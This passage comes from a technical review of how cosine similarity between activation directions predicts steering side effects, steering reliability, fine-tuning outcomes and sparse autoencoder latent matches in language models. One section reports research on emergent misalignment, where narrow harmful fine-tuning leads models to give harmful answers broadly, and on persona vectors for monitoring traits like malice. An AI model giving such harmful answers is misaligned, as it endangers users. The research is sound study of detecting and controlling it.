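The figure that ignores signs is the relevant one for someone who wants to rule out side effects. A cosine near zero barely indicated that the effect would be small. This may be partly because the effects were often small anyway. They averaged about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths, where sampling error could easily change their order. That explanation doesn't apply to the effects Ong and colleagues measured, which were repeatable. In their matrices, the affected behaviour alone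 accounted for 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, and the steered behaviour alone for only 5 to 15%.

### Similar effects on other behaviours

There is another sense in which similar directions could have similar side effects. If v_A and v_B are close, steering with either should have much the same effect on a third behaviour C. This follows from the formula for small changes without any assumption about how steering vectors relate to gradients:

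g_C · v_A − g_C · v_B = g_C · (v_A − v_B)

If v_A and v_B have length 1 and a cosine of c, the length of v_A − v_B is √(2 − 2c). Their effects on C can therefore differ by at most √(2 − 2c) times the largest effect of any vector of length 1. This limit is 14% at a cosine of 0.99, 45% at 0.9 and 100% at 0.5, so it rules out a large difference only when the vectors are nearly identical.

In practice, similar directions can have similar side effects even where the guarantee does not apply. One reference method in Ong and colleagues takes a new steering vector, finds the known vector with the highest cosine, and copies that vector's measured side effects. The resulting rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.47 to 0.52, better than the probe-based forecast and about two to four times as high as using the cosine as a direct prediction.

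This is the best result for cosine similarity in their experiments, though the dominant pattern in the matrix probably makes it easier to achieve. The neighbour gives much of the ranking correctly as long as both it and the new vector make the model more elaborate, or both make it more terse. The method also requires a library of vectors with measured side effects, and it is a sensible use of the cosine where one exists.

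### Spillover between pairs of opposites

The evidence is more favourable for word meanings. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied 32 scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For each scale, they averaged the activation differences between ten pairs of antonyms to get a direction, or semantic axis. They compared these axes with ratings of 360 words on the same scales, from a survey of 1,750 people. When two axes had a high cosine in the models, people's ratings on the two matching scales tended to be highly correlated.

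To test for side effects, they asked a model whether it associated a word, such as "piano", more with one adjective, such as "soft", or with its opposite, and compared the probabilities of the two adjectives as the next word of the answer. They then repeated the question while adding a vector along another axis to the activations at the positions of "piano" only. The vector was 33% as long as the activation there. It could not directly promote "soft" as the next word, because the model first had to use the changed representation of "piano" to choose its answer. They averaged the changes over all 360 words and both steering directions.

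Steering "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, made the model more likely to call it soft. Kozlowski and Boutyline say the cosine strongly predicts both the direction and the size of such spillover. They show the relation in scatter plots but give no coefficient in the text, so it is hard to compare with the 19% or the 0.290. The main analysis used Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

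In the 70-billion-parameter model, the side effects were about ten times smaller. Steering also had a much weaker effect on the intended axis, so Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer in general, not that its axes are more independent. Cosine similarity can therefore predict the order of the side effects in both models, even though the same cosine corresponds to a serious side effect in one and a negligible one in the other.

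The choice of scale also affects how large the effects appear. In Qwen3 1.7B, many spillover effects seemed near zero when measured as changes in probability, because the model was already almost certain of its answer. Doubling the odds of a word raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but from 1% to only about 2%. When the researchers measured changes in logits instead, the cluster of near-zero effects disappeared. The same problem may contribute to the weak results on size elsewhere, because a score on a 1-to-4 scale also has little room to move when it is already near one end.

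Much of the relation could come from a single distinction between good and bad. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the first three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the axes, compared with about 9% if the axes had been perpendicular. The first component corresponded to positive and negative evaluation. Adding a vector that makes a word "better" should therefore shift it on every evaluative scale, which is a real side effect that the cosine predicts correctly. Removing the first component from all the axes and repeating the comparison would test whether the cosine also predicts anything more specific. The correlations between people's survey ratings would be another useful baseline. If they predict the spillover equally well, the prediction doesn't require the model's activations.

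### Logical validity and plausibility

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) examines a known error and looks for a corresponding pattern in the activations. Models, like people, often call a valid argument invalid when its conclusion is implausible, as in "All flowers are animals; all roses are flowers; therefore all roses are animals." When Qwen2.5 32B had to answer immediately, it recognized 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones. For invalid arguments, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was implausible and 68% when it was plausible. The average of the two gaps, called the content effect, is 0.35 on a scale from 0 (plausibility has no influence) to 1 (plausibility determines every answer).

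Researchers computed one difference-in-means direction between arguments a model called valid and invalid, and another between statements it called true and false. In the layers where these vectors could flip most of the model's answers, their average cosine was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models their paper examines most closely. The validity direction had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the directions for two other yes-or-no classifications: whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another.

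The bias also tended to be larger when the cosine was higher. Across ten models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and several wordings of the prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017). This estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.010 to 0.101). The 57 combinations of model and prompt come from only ten models in three families, and different wordings for the same model are not independent tests. The regression includes a separate average bias for each model, which partly addresses this.

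Letting the models reason step by step reduced their bias, lowering the content effect by 0.19 on average and from 0.35 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5 32B. The cosines did not differ significantly between prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. The cosine may therefore indicate which models are prone to the error, but not how often a model will make it under given conditions.

Steering gave more direct evidence of a link. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector flipped judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity vector flipped judgements of truth. The success rate exceeded 75% in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, and reached about 50% in the tenth, Qwen3 4B.

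Geometry suggests why a cosine of about 0.5 might be enough. Suppose the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" lies halfway between the two class means, and the validity and plausibility vectors are equally long. A typical activation is then half a vector's length from the boundary. Adding the plausibility vector moves it along the validity direction by the cosine times that vector's full length, so a cosine above 0.5 moves it across the boundary. A vector with a cosine of 0.1 would move it only a fifth of the way. Steering judgements of validity with the harmlessness vector would test this prediction and show whether any strong vector can flip the answers.

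It is less clear that the vectors represent validity and plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the activations just before the answer by which answer the model gave. "Valid" and "true" are both positive verdicts, so the two vectors may share a component for giving a positive verdict. The control tasks rule out an effect of having two options or similar vocabulary, but they don't test for this component, because "broader term" and "narrower term" are not positive and negative verdicts. Judging whether sentences are grammatical would be a closer control because it does require such verdicts.

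The researchers also reduced the bias by adding 1.5 times the difference between the mean activations for the two tasks. At the best layer in Qwen2.5 32B, this cut the content effect from 0.35 to 0.07 without reducing accuracy. Adding the same vector to all the activations for a task moves both classes equally, so the difference between their means doesn't change. The validity direction at that layer and its cosine with the plausibility direction therefore stay the same, apart from the effect of examples that switch class because the model changes its answer. The researchers describe the intervention as separating validity from plausibility, but the result is further evidence that the bias depends on more than this angle.

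### What could explain the disagreement

The four designs differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What the vectors represent | Outcome | Relation to the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | Up to 52 assistant behaviours | Judge's ratings of free text | 1 to 19% of held-out variation |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | 7 assistant behaviours | Choice between two answers | Rank correlation of 0.29 with signs, 0.04 without |
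| Kozlowski and Boutyline | 32 pairs of opposites for words | Choice between two adjectives | Strong, shown in scatter plots |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Validity and plausibility | Bias without steering, and answers flipped by steering | Higher cosine, stronger bias across models |

Only Ong and colleagues used held-out testing, but this explains little of the difference. They fitted only a slope and an intercept to more than 2,000 effects, so their prediction from the cosine would look only slightly better without the held-out test. Measurement noise does not explain their result either, because the matrix was repeatable. Some behaviours are easier to change than others, but this does not explain the result either. When they removed that factor by ranking the effects of different vectors on the same behaviour, the unmodified cosine still had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.23.

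The outcome measure can't be the whole explanation, because *How Far Can You Steer?* also used a choice between two answers and found a weak relation. One might expect cosines to predict such a choice better than they predict a judge's rating of a long response, since the choice is closer to the logits.

All four studies contrast each property with its own opposite, so the cause is unlikely to be a common contrast set, which can raise the cosine between unrelated vectors to 0.5. The choice of concepts and layers may matter more. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose two concepts they already suspected of interfering, and averaged the cosine only over layers where steering worked well. *How Far Can You Steer?* includes every pair of behaviours at seven fixed depths, even where steering had little effect.

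The explanation that best fits the formula is that the vectors closely matched the outcomes being measured. Kozlowski and Boutyline built the soft–hard axis from the activations of words like "soft" and "hard", then measured whether the model said "soft" or "hard". Bertolazzi and colleagues took their vectors from the position where the model was about to answer, then measured those answers. In both cases, a concept's steering vector has a good chance of lying close to the gradient of its score. That is less likely for a thoroughness vector, which comes from the last position of a prompt, because the score depends on hundreds of later tokens and on a judge's idea of thoroughness. Results for word embeddings are similar. The association test predicted bias in linking pronouns to occupations when it used the same words, but it predicted hate speech detection poorly even then.

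Combining the designs would test this explanation. One could steer "piano" along the beautiful–ugly axis, have the model write a paragraph about pianos, and ask a judge how soft the piano seems. If the cosine predicts these ratings as well as it predicted the choice of adjective, the type of concept matters more than the outcome measured. If the cosine doesn't predict the ratings, the earlier prediction depended on measuring the same words that defined the axis.

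## Predicting steering reliability and the results of fine-tuning

Even a steering vector without side effects can fail to change the behaviour it was built for. Cosines between the examples used to build a vector partly indicate how well it will work. Researchers have also used directions in activation space to predict how a model changes after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Both methods have worked in some cases, but they often become uninformative when the format of the prompts or the training data changes.

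### Variation between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets. Most of the datasets consist of questions with two possible answers, one of which matches a behaviour such as accepting changes to one's goals. The researchers appended each answer separately to its question, took the difference between the two resulting activations, and averaged these differences to get a steering vector. They then measured how much the vector raised the logit of the matching answer relative to the other one.

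The effect varied widely between questions. For every behaviour, steering moved the model away from the matching answer on some questions, and in several datasets on almost half. Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels. The matching answer was labelled "A" as often as "B", so that the vector would not simply promote one letter. The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the easier letter depended on the dataset.

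Steering vectors usually kept working when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's instructions, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. That is a drawback, because people often steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't normally do.

### Agreement among the examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the examples themselves, and Braun extended the work in a thesis. They used 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 pairs of examples for each vector and 500 other questions to test it. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the two activations for question i, and let s be the steering vector, which is the average of all the Δᵢ. Their measure is

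directional agreement = mean of cos(Δᵢ, s) over the training pairs

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and Braun reports that both rank correlations are statistically significant. In the six most steerable datasets, 9.5 to 22.5% of the questions were anti-steerable, depending on how the researchers wrote the training prompts. In the six least steerable datasets, about half were.

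If all the differences have the same length ℓ, the agreement has a simple form:

mean of cos(Δᵢ, s) = (s · s) / (ℓ‖s‖) = ‖s‖ / ℓ

The steering vector is the average of the differences, so it is shorter than they are when they point in different directions and partly cancel. In the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to an agreement below 0.25. Even unrelated differences would have an expected agreement slightly above zero, because each one is part of the average. For 250 of them, it would be 1/√250, or about 0.06.

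This formula also suggests that some of the correlation with effect size is automatic. The researchers steered with s at its original length, so a dataset with low agreement got a shorter vector, and a shorter vector usually has a smaller effect. The correlation with the share of anti-steerable questions is better evidence because, for small changes, a vector's length does not affect whether it moves an answer in the right direction.

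The answer letters could cause much of the disagreement. Suppose each difference is b + t or b − t, where b represents the behaviour and t the contrast between "A" and "B". If t is perpendicular to b, the agreement is 1/√5, or about 0.45, when t is twice as long as b, and 1/√17, or about 0.24, when t is four times as long. With many examples, the letters cancel in the average, s, which is close to b in both cases. With only ten examples, chance typically leaves about a third of t in s. In the second case, that remainder is longer than b, so s mostly represents the letter contrast.

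Braun measured how many examples it takes to get a stable vector by comparing vectors from random subsets with the vector from 500 pairs. In most datasets the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Each subset is part of the full set, so even if the differences had nothing in common, 150 pairs would give a baseline cosine of about √(150/500), or 0.55. The more steerable datasets generally needed fewer pairs. Adding examples makes the average more precise without making the individual differences more aligned with each other.

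### Separation between the classes

The other predictor is how well the steering vector separates the two classes of activations. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto s and computed

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(½(variance₁ + variance₂))

If the class means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap considerably. Datasets with a higher d′ were more steerable. Agreement and d′ are correlated, so the result for d′ does not independently confirm the result for agreement.

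The distance between the classes may be uninformative unless compared with their spread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. This doesn't contradict Braun's result, because classes 10 apart with a standard deviation of 20 overlap more than classes 2 apart with a standard deviation of 0.5.

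Braun also measured separation along the direction of the best linear classifier, Σ⁻¹δ, and found no significant correlation with separation along s. But Braun fitted and tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations. With 4,096 entries per activation, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so the test would need held-out examples.

Braun cautions that none of this establishes causation. Agreement and successful steering may both result from the model having a single consistent direction for the behaviour. The evidence also comes from one older model choosing between two answers rather than writing free text.

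### Higher agreement without better steering

Changing the prompts can raise the agreement for a given behaviour, so it partly tests causation. Braun and colleagues built vectors in seven ways, using different combinations of an appended answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. When the prompts had an instruction but no appended answer, agreement was so high that, in most datasets, a vector built from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector built from all the data.

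Steering did not improve correspondingly. No type of prompt steered clearly better than the others, and 29% to 43% of the test questions were anti-steerable, depending on the type. A likely reason is that every positive prompt in a dataset contained the same instruction, and every negative prompt contained the opposite instruction. Each difference then includes a shared component for the instruction, which raises the cosines whether or not it affects the answers. Comparing agreement between behaviours is therefore fair only when the prompts have the same format. However, all the tests used the original format, which may have favoured vectors built from similar prompts.

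Steering vectors for the same behaviour made from different types of prompt had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Their average effects were still similar, and datasets that were easy to steer with one vector tended to be easy with the others. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative, so two vectors can have similar average effects but work on different questions.

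### A correlation produced by pooling

A relation between groups can differ from the relation within each group, and pooling the groups hides this. Nadaf gives an extreme example with function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. For each of three tasks, he extracted vectors from 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using eight prompt templates. He then tested whether a vector from one template, such as "The opposite of hot is cold", worked with another, such as "antonym(hot) = cold".

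Over all 2,688 combinations, the correlation between the cosine of the two templates' vectors and the accuracy after transfer was −0.572. Taken at face value, similar vectors transfer worse. Separating the tasks gives a different picture:

| Task | Base model: accuracy on own template | Base model: correlation | Instruction-tuned: accuracy on own template | Instruction-tuned: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
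| Antonyms | 0.573 | −0.152 | 0.649 | 0.263 |
| Capitalizing | 0.000 | −0.099 | 0.111 | 0.010 |
| Reversing sentiment | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| All three pooled | | −0.572 | | −0.361 |

In two of the three tasks, the vectors barely worked even with their own template. These vectors also tended to have high cosines with one another, probably because they mostly represented formatting that the templates shared. The antonym vectors had lower cosines and moderate accuracy. Pooling the three tasks therefore gives a negative correlation between cosine and accuracy.

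Nadaf calls this a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. In the base model, the correlation changes sign in only one task and becomes much weaker in the others. For the two tasks whose vectors don't work, there is hardly any transfer to predict, so their correlations mean little. The antonym task is the only real test, and its correlation has opposite signs in the two versions of the model. The published p-value, below 10⁻²³³, is also misleading because it treats the 2,688 combinations as independent, although they come from only 384 vectors.

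Even for antonyms, a high cosine did not guarantee high accuracy. In the base model, 448 combinations had a cosine above 0.8, and 438 of them had an accuracy below 0.4. The two broken tasks accounted for 428 of those 438. If no combination from those tasks reached 0.4, then 20 of the 448 came from the antonym task, and 10 of those 20 had an accuracy below 0.4.

This work has not been peer reviewed. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of language models, and because it fell short of their standard for new users. Neither reason concerns an error in the data. Nadaf announced a larger study of 12 tasks and six models. Until the results are replicated, the post is best used as an illustration of the pooling problem.

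The same check would be useful for Braun's correlations. Some of the 36 datasets use "Yes" and "No" as answers, and others use "A" and "B". If one format produces both higher agreement and larger effects, agreement and effect size could correlate across all the datasets even if they are unrelated within each format.

### Movement along a trait direction

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used directions to track how fine-tuning changes a model's character. A persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for responses that show a trait, such as malice, and for responses that suppress it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It also describes using the vector for monitoring, since the projection of the last prompt token's activation onto the vector predicts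 how strongly the next response will show the trait.

For fine-tuning, the relevant quantity is the average change in activations, Δ, from before training to after it. The movement along a persona vector v is the projection

Δ · v / ‖v‖ = ‖Δ‖ cos(Δ, v)

A projection depends on how far the activations moved, but a cosine does not. Suppose one fine-tune moves the activations by 10 units, with a cosine of 0.2 to the trait direction, and another moves them by 2 units, with a cosine of 0.6. The projections are 2 and 1.2, so the first fine-tune moves the activations further along the trait direction despite its lower cosine. Since a vector's effect on behaviour also grows with its length, the projection is the more suitable predictor.

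*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the finding that persona vectors predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning, and suggests a simple explanation. Fine-tuning can amount to adding a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector points along v, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers partial support, since the changes that narrow fine-tuning caused on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts were moderately to highly similar.

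The projection onto a persona vector can correlate strongly with its trait even if the vector is not specific to that trait. Suppose three fine-tunes move the activations by 1, 2 and 3 units along one common axis, and malice and flattery both rise in the same proportion. The projection of these shifts onto any vector that has a positive cosine similarity with the axis then correlates perfectly with both traits. *Persona Vectors* therefore includes a cross-trait baseline, the correlation between movement along one trait's vector and changes in other traits. A vector's correlation with its own trait is evidence of specificity only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

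*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found a common axis after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B towards 24 traits and measuring the average change in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had positive cosines, even when the traits were behavioural opposites. A shared component accounted for about 52% of each change's length. If the remaining parts were unrelated, that component alone would give every pair a cosine of about 0.52², or 0.27.

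Removing the shared component did not make the directions for opposite traits point in opposite directions. Of six groups of traits that tended to change together in behaviour, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. This may be partly because the prompts were neutral. A model trained to be honest and one trained to lie need not differ much on prompts that give them no occasion to lie. Persona vectors partly avoid this problem because they are computed from responses that show the trait.

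There is also evidence that persona directions persist through later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors for four traits from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found that they still steered the finished, instruction-tuned model. This is a stronger result than a high cosine between the early and late vectors would be, because steering tests the behaviour directly.

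### Whether misaligned fine-tunes share a direction

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, computed a difference-in-means direction for misalignment in several such fine-tunes and concluded that the fine-tunes converge on a similar direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosines were mostly above 0.8.

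According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the original researchers also ablated the direction at every layer of one fine-tuned model, which cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. The direction is clearly important in that model, but the researchers note that its effectiveness does not rule out a representation with several dimensions.

The same account gives a reason not to equate this direction with what fine-tuning adds to the model. One fine-tune learned to add a single vector to the residual stream, and that vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the misalignment direction from that vector lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. By layer 40, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine of 0.42, so later layers made the two more similar, as they did with steering vectors. All the fine-tunes also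 started from the same released model, so their agreement is evidence about how that model changes, not about language models in general.

Li and colleagues tested whether the convergence extends to other kinds of training data. They computed misalignment directions in two 32-billion-parameter models, using datasets that included medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences rewritten as programming exercises. The table gives cosines averaged over layers.

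| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
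| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

Format affected the cosine more than subject did. The direction for medical advice was closer to the direction for aesthetic preferences in the same conversational format than to the direction for medical advice in the form of code. The high cosines in the earlier work may therefore be partly due to the similar format of its datasets. Some of the low values could come from noise, since a model that rarely misbehaves provides few misaligned answers to average. The split-half cosine of each direction would show how much noise contributes, but noise alone would not make a cosine consistently negative.

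An ablation confirmed that the directions are not interchangeable. Olmo fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The near-zero cosine between the two directions correctly suggested that the second would not work as a substitute for the first, but it did not predict that removing the second would more than triple the rate of misaligned answers.

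One possible explanation is that ablation can act like steering. Ablation, like debiasing by projection, sets the component along a direction to zero. If an activation normally has a component of −5 along a direction d of length 1, ablation raises that component to 0, which is the same as adding 5d. Removing a "misalignment direction" can therefore push the model towards misalignment. One could test this by setting the component to its average in the model before fine-tuning instead of to zero.

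Even if fine-tuned models share a direction, different parts of the network could produce it in each model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines this separately, comparing which attention heads contribute to the direction in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 3B and how those heads affect behaviour.

### Predicting misalignment before training

Li and colleagues had more success predicting the results of fine-tuning from the cosine between a prompt and the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they computed the cosine between the original model's activation on that prompt and its average activation on the training prompts. This uses only the model before fine-tuning, so the prediction can be made in advance. A language model then rated how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer to each test prompt was. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers.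 Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance (1 minus the cosine) and harmfulness was −0.73.

The reported correlation overstates how well the cosine predicts a single answer. Before computing it, the researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the best layer, although many other layers showed the same relation. If the ratings scatter independently around a straight line, a correlation of about −0.22 between single prompts would produce one of about −0.72 between averages of 20. The cosine would then explain about 5% of the variation between prompts. It could still help find the kinds of prompt most at risk.

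Open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets, and they leave more room for a harmful answer. They did not tend to be closer to the insecure code dataset, but the relation between distance and harmful answers held there too. The researchers also told four unmodified models to behave maliciously. For these models, the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 and averaged −0.08, so distance from the training data does not generally predict which prompts lead a badly behaved model to give harmful answers.

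The effects of small changes to a prompt were harder to predict. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to the end of them, which changed the harmfulness of the answers considerably. In three fine-tuned models, the correlation between distance and the new ratings was only −0.23 to 0.07. Projections onto the misalignment direction did better in some cases, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.69.

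The most consistent predictor was a direction fitted to the harmfulness ratings of the 822 prompts, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. As in the forecasts of side effects, a direction trained to predict the measured behaviour did better than one built to represent the concept. But fitting this direction requires ratings from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot replace the forecast made before training.

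## Matching sparse autoencoder latents by their decoder vectors

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations have their latents in unrelated orders, so latent 512 in one may correspond to latent 7,041 in the other, or to none. Researchers usually look for counterparts by comparing decoder vectors, the vectors that latents add to the reconstruction when active. They often count two latents as the same feature if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The comparison takes little compute because it needs only the SAEs' weights.

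A researcher can match each latent to its nearest neighbour, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. The two methods give nearly the same matches in practice.

A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, and the closest of 16,384 random vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.14 with a given direction. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are still far from identical. They are 46 degrees apart, and if both have length 1, their difference has length 0.77.

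### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately.) Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

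Their criterion also used the encoder vectors, the weights that determine when each latent is active. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vector and matching by decoder vector gave the same counterpart, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. About 35% of the latents in one Pythia run had no counterpart in any of eight other runs.

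Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its explanation accurately predicted where it would be active, but its best match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. A clear explanation is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same latent.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent from one run recurred in the others. It matched latents only by their decoder vectors, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, a latent recurred in 75% of the runs, which is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differed.

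How often latents recur also depends on the type of SAE. Most of these experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token. An older type penalizes the total activation strength instead. It had almost no latents that rarely recurred, but it explained 83 to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAEs.

Recurrence is some evidence of how much a latent matters. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents that nearly always recurred and, separately, groups of latents that almost never did. They made the second groups four times as large to compensate for those latents' lower activity, but removing them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of recurring latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations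 of latents could still score well.

As a group, the latents that failed to recur occupied similar subspaces in every run, so they were not just noise. Different runs probably divided the same subspace along different axes. A latent without a close match may therefore represent something that the other SAE spreads over several latents.

### Decoder, activation and causal similarity

The decoder cosine omits when the latents are active and what they do to the output. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore define three similarities. Let hⱼ be the activation strength of latent j, dⱼ its decoder vector scaled to length 1, and eⱼ the change in the model's output when the latent is ablated. With E for the average over inputs,

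decoder similarity = dⱼ · dₖ

activation similarity = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

causal similarity = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E[‖eⱼ‖²] E[‖eₖ‖²])

All three are cosines, but of different things: decoder vectors, lists of strengths across inputs, and lists of output changes across inputs.

Their proof that decoder and activation similarity are independent uses two small examples. In one, every activation is zg, where g is a fixed unit vector and z is a positive number. One latent is active with strength z when z is at most 2, and another is active with strength z when z is greater than 2. Both have the decoder vector g, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

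For the reverse case, let every activation be z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. One latent has decoder vector g₁, the other has g₂, and both always activate with strength z. Their decoder similarity is 0, but their activation similarity is 1. The SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly in both examples, so low reconstruction error does not rule out either kind of disagreement.

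Causal similarity has a simple form if the ablations are small and the Jacobian J is the same for every input. Ablating latent j then changes the output by −hⱼJdⱼ, and the strengths separate from the directions:

causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The last factor is the cosine of effects. Suppose the decoder vectors point along (7, 1) and (7, −1), so their decoder similarity is 48/50, or 0.96. On three inputs, one latent activates with strengths 4, 3 and 0, and the other with strengths 4, 0 and 3. Their activation similarity is 16/25, or 0.64. If J multiplies the first entry by 2 and the second by 7, the effects point along (14, 7) and (14, −7), and their cosine is 147/245, or 0.6. The causal similarity is 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.38, much lower than the decoder similarity.

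If J varies between inputs, the product no longer holds in general. For example, two latents might always be active with equal strength but have the same effect on half of the inputs and opposite effects on the rest. If all the effects are equally large, the latents' causal similarity is 0 even though their activation similarity is 1. Regardless of J, two latents that are never active together have a causal similarity of 0, because on every input at least one of the output changes is zero.

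Activation similarity depends on the text used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues found that SAEs trained with different seeds on a one-million-parameter model of children's stories disagreed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals. Their main experiments measure activation similarity but not causal similarity, so they do not show how often the two differ.

### Different dictionary sizes and different layers

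Leask and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.7 when they matched latents between SAEs of different sizes. A larger dictionary often splits a latent into several more specific ones. In the idealized version that Suvorikova's group analyse, each specific latent has the same decoder vector as the original, and so a decoder similarity of 1 with it, but each is active on a different part of the inputs. If four latents divide the original's squared activation strength equally, each has an activation similarity of only √(1/4), or 0.5, with the original, and ablating one leaves the other three in place.

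Absorption can also produce false matches. Suppose one SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", with perpendicular decoder vectors. On "lion", a second SAE may turn off its L latent and use a single latent that combines both contributions. If the contributions are equally strong, the combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the original two. A rule that accepts every pair with a cosine of at least 0.7 would then match it to both, although they are perpendicular to each other. Nearest-neighbour matching would pair the two SAEs' L latents at a cosine of 1, although only the first is active on "lion".

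Researchers reported good matches between SAEs for adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using the public Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the collection's developers that all its SAEs started from the same random seed. If two SAEs start with the same decoder vectors, some of their similarity after training may come from initialization rather than from anything the layers share. Retraining one SAE from a different seed would show how much of the similarity comes from initialization.

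Matches can also be tested by their effect on the model's behaviour. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, replaced latents in one layer's SAE with their matches from another layer and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. A small decline supports the match only if the predictions depended on the replaced latents, so it helps to compare it with the decline from removing those latents without a replacement.

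### Ablating both latents of a pair

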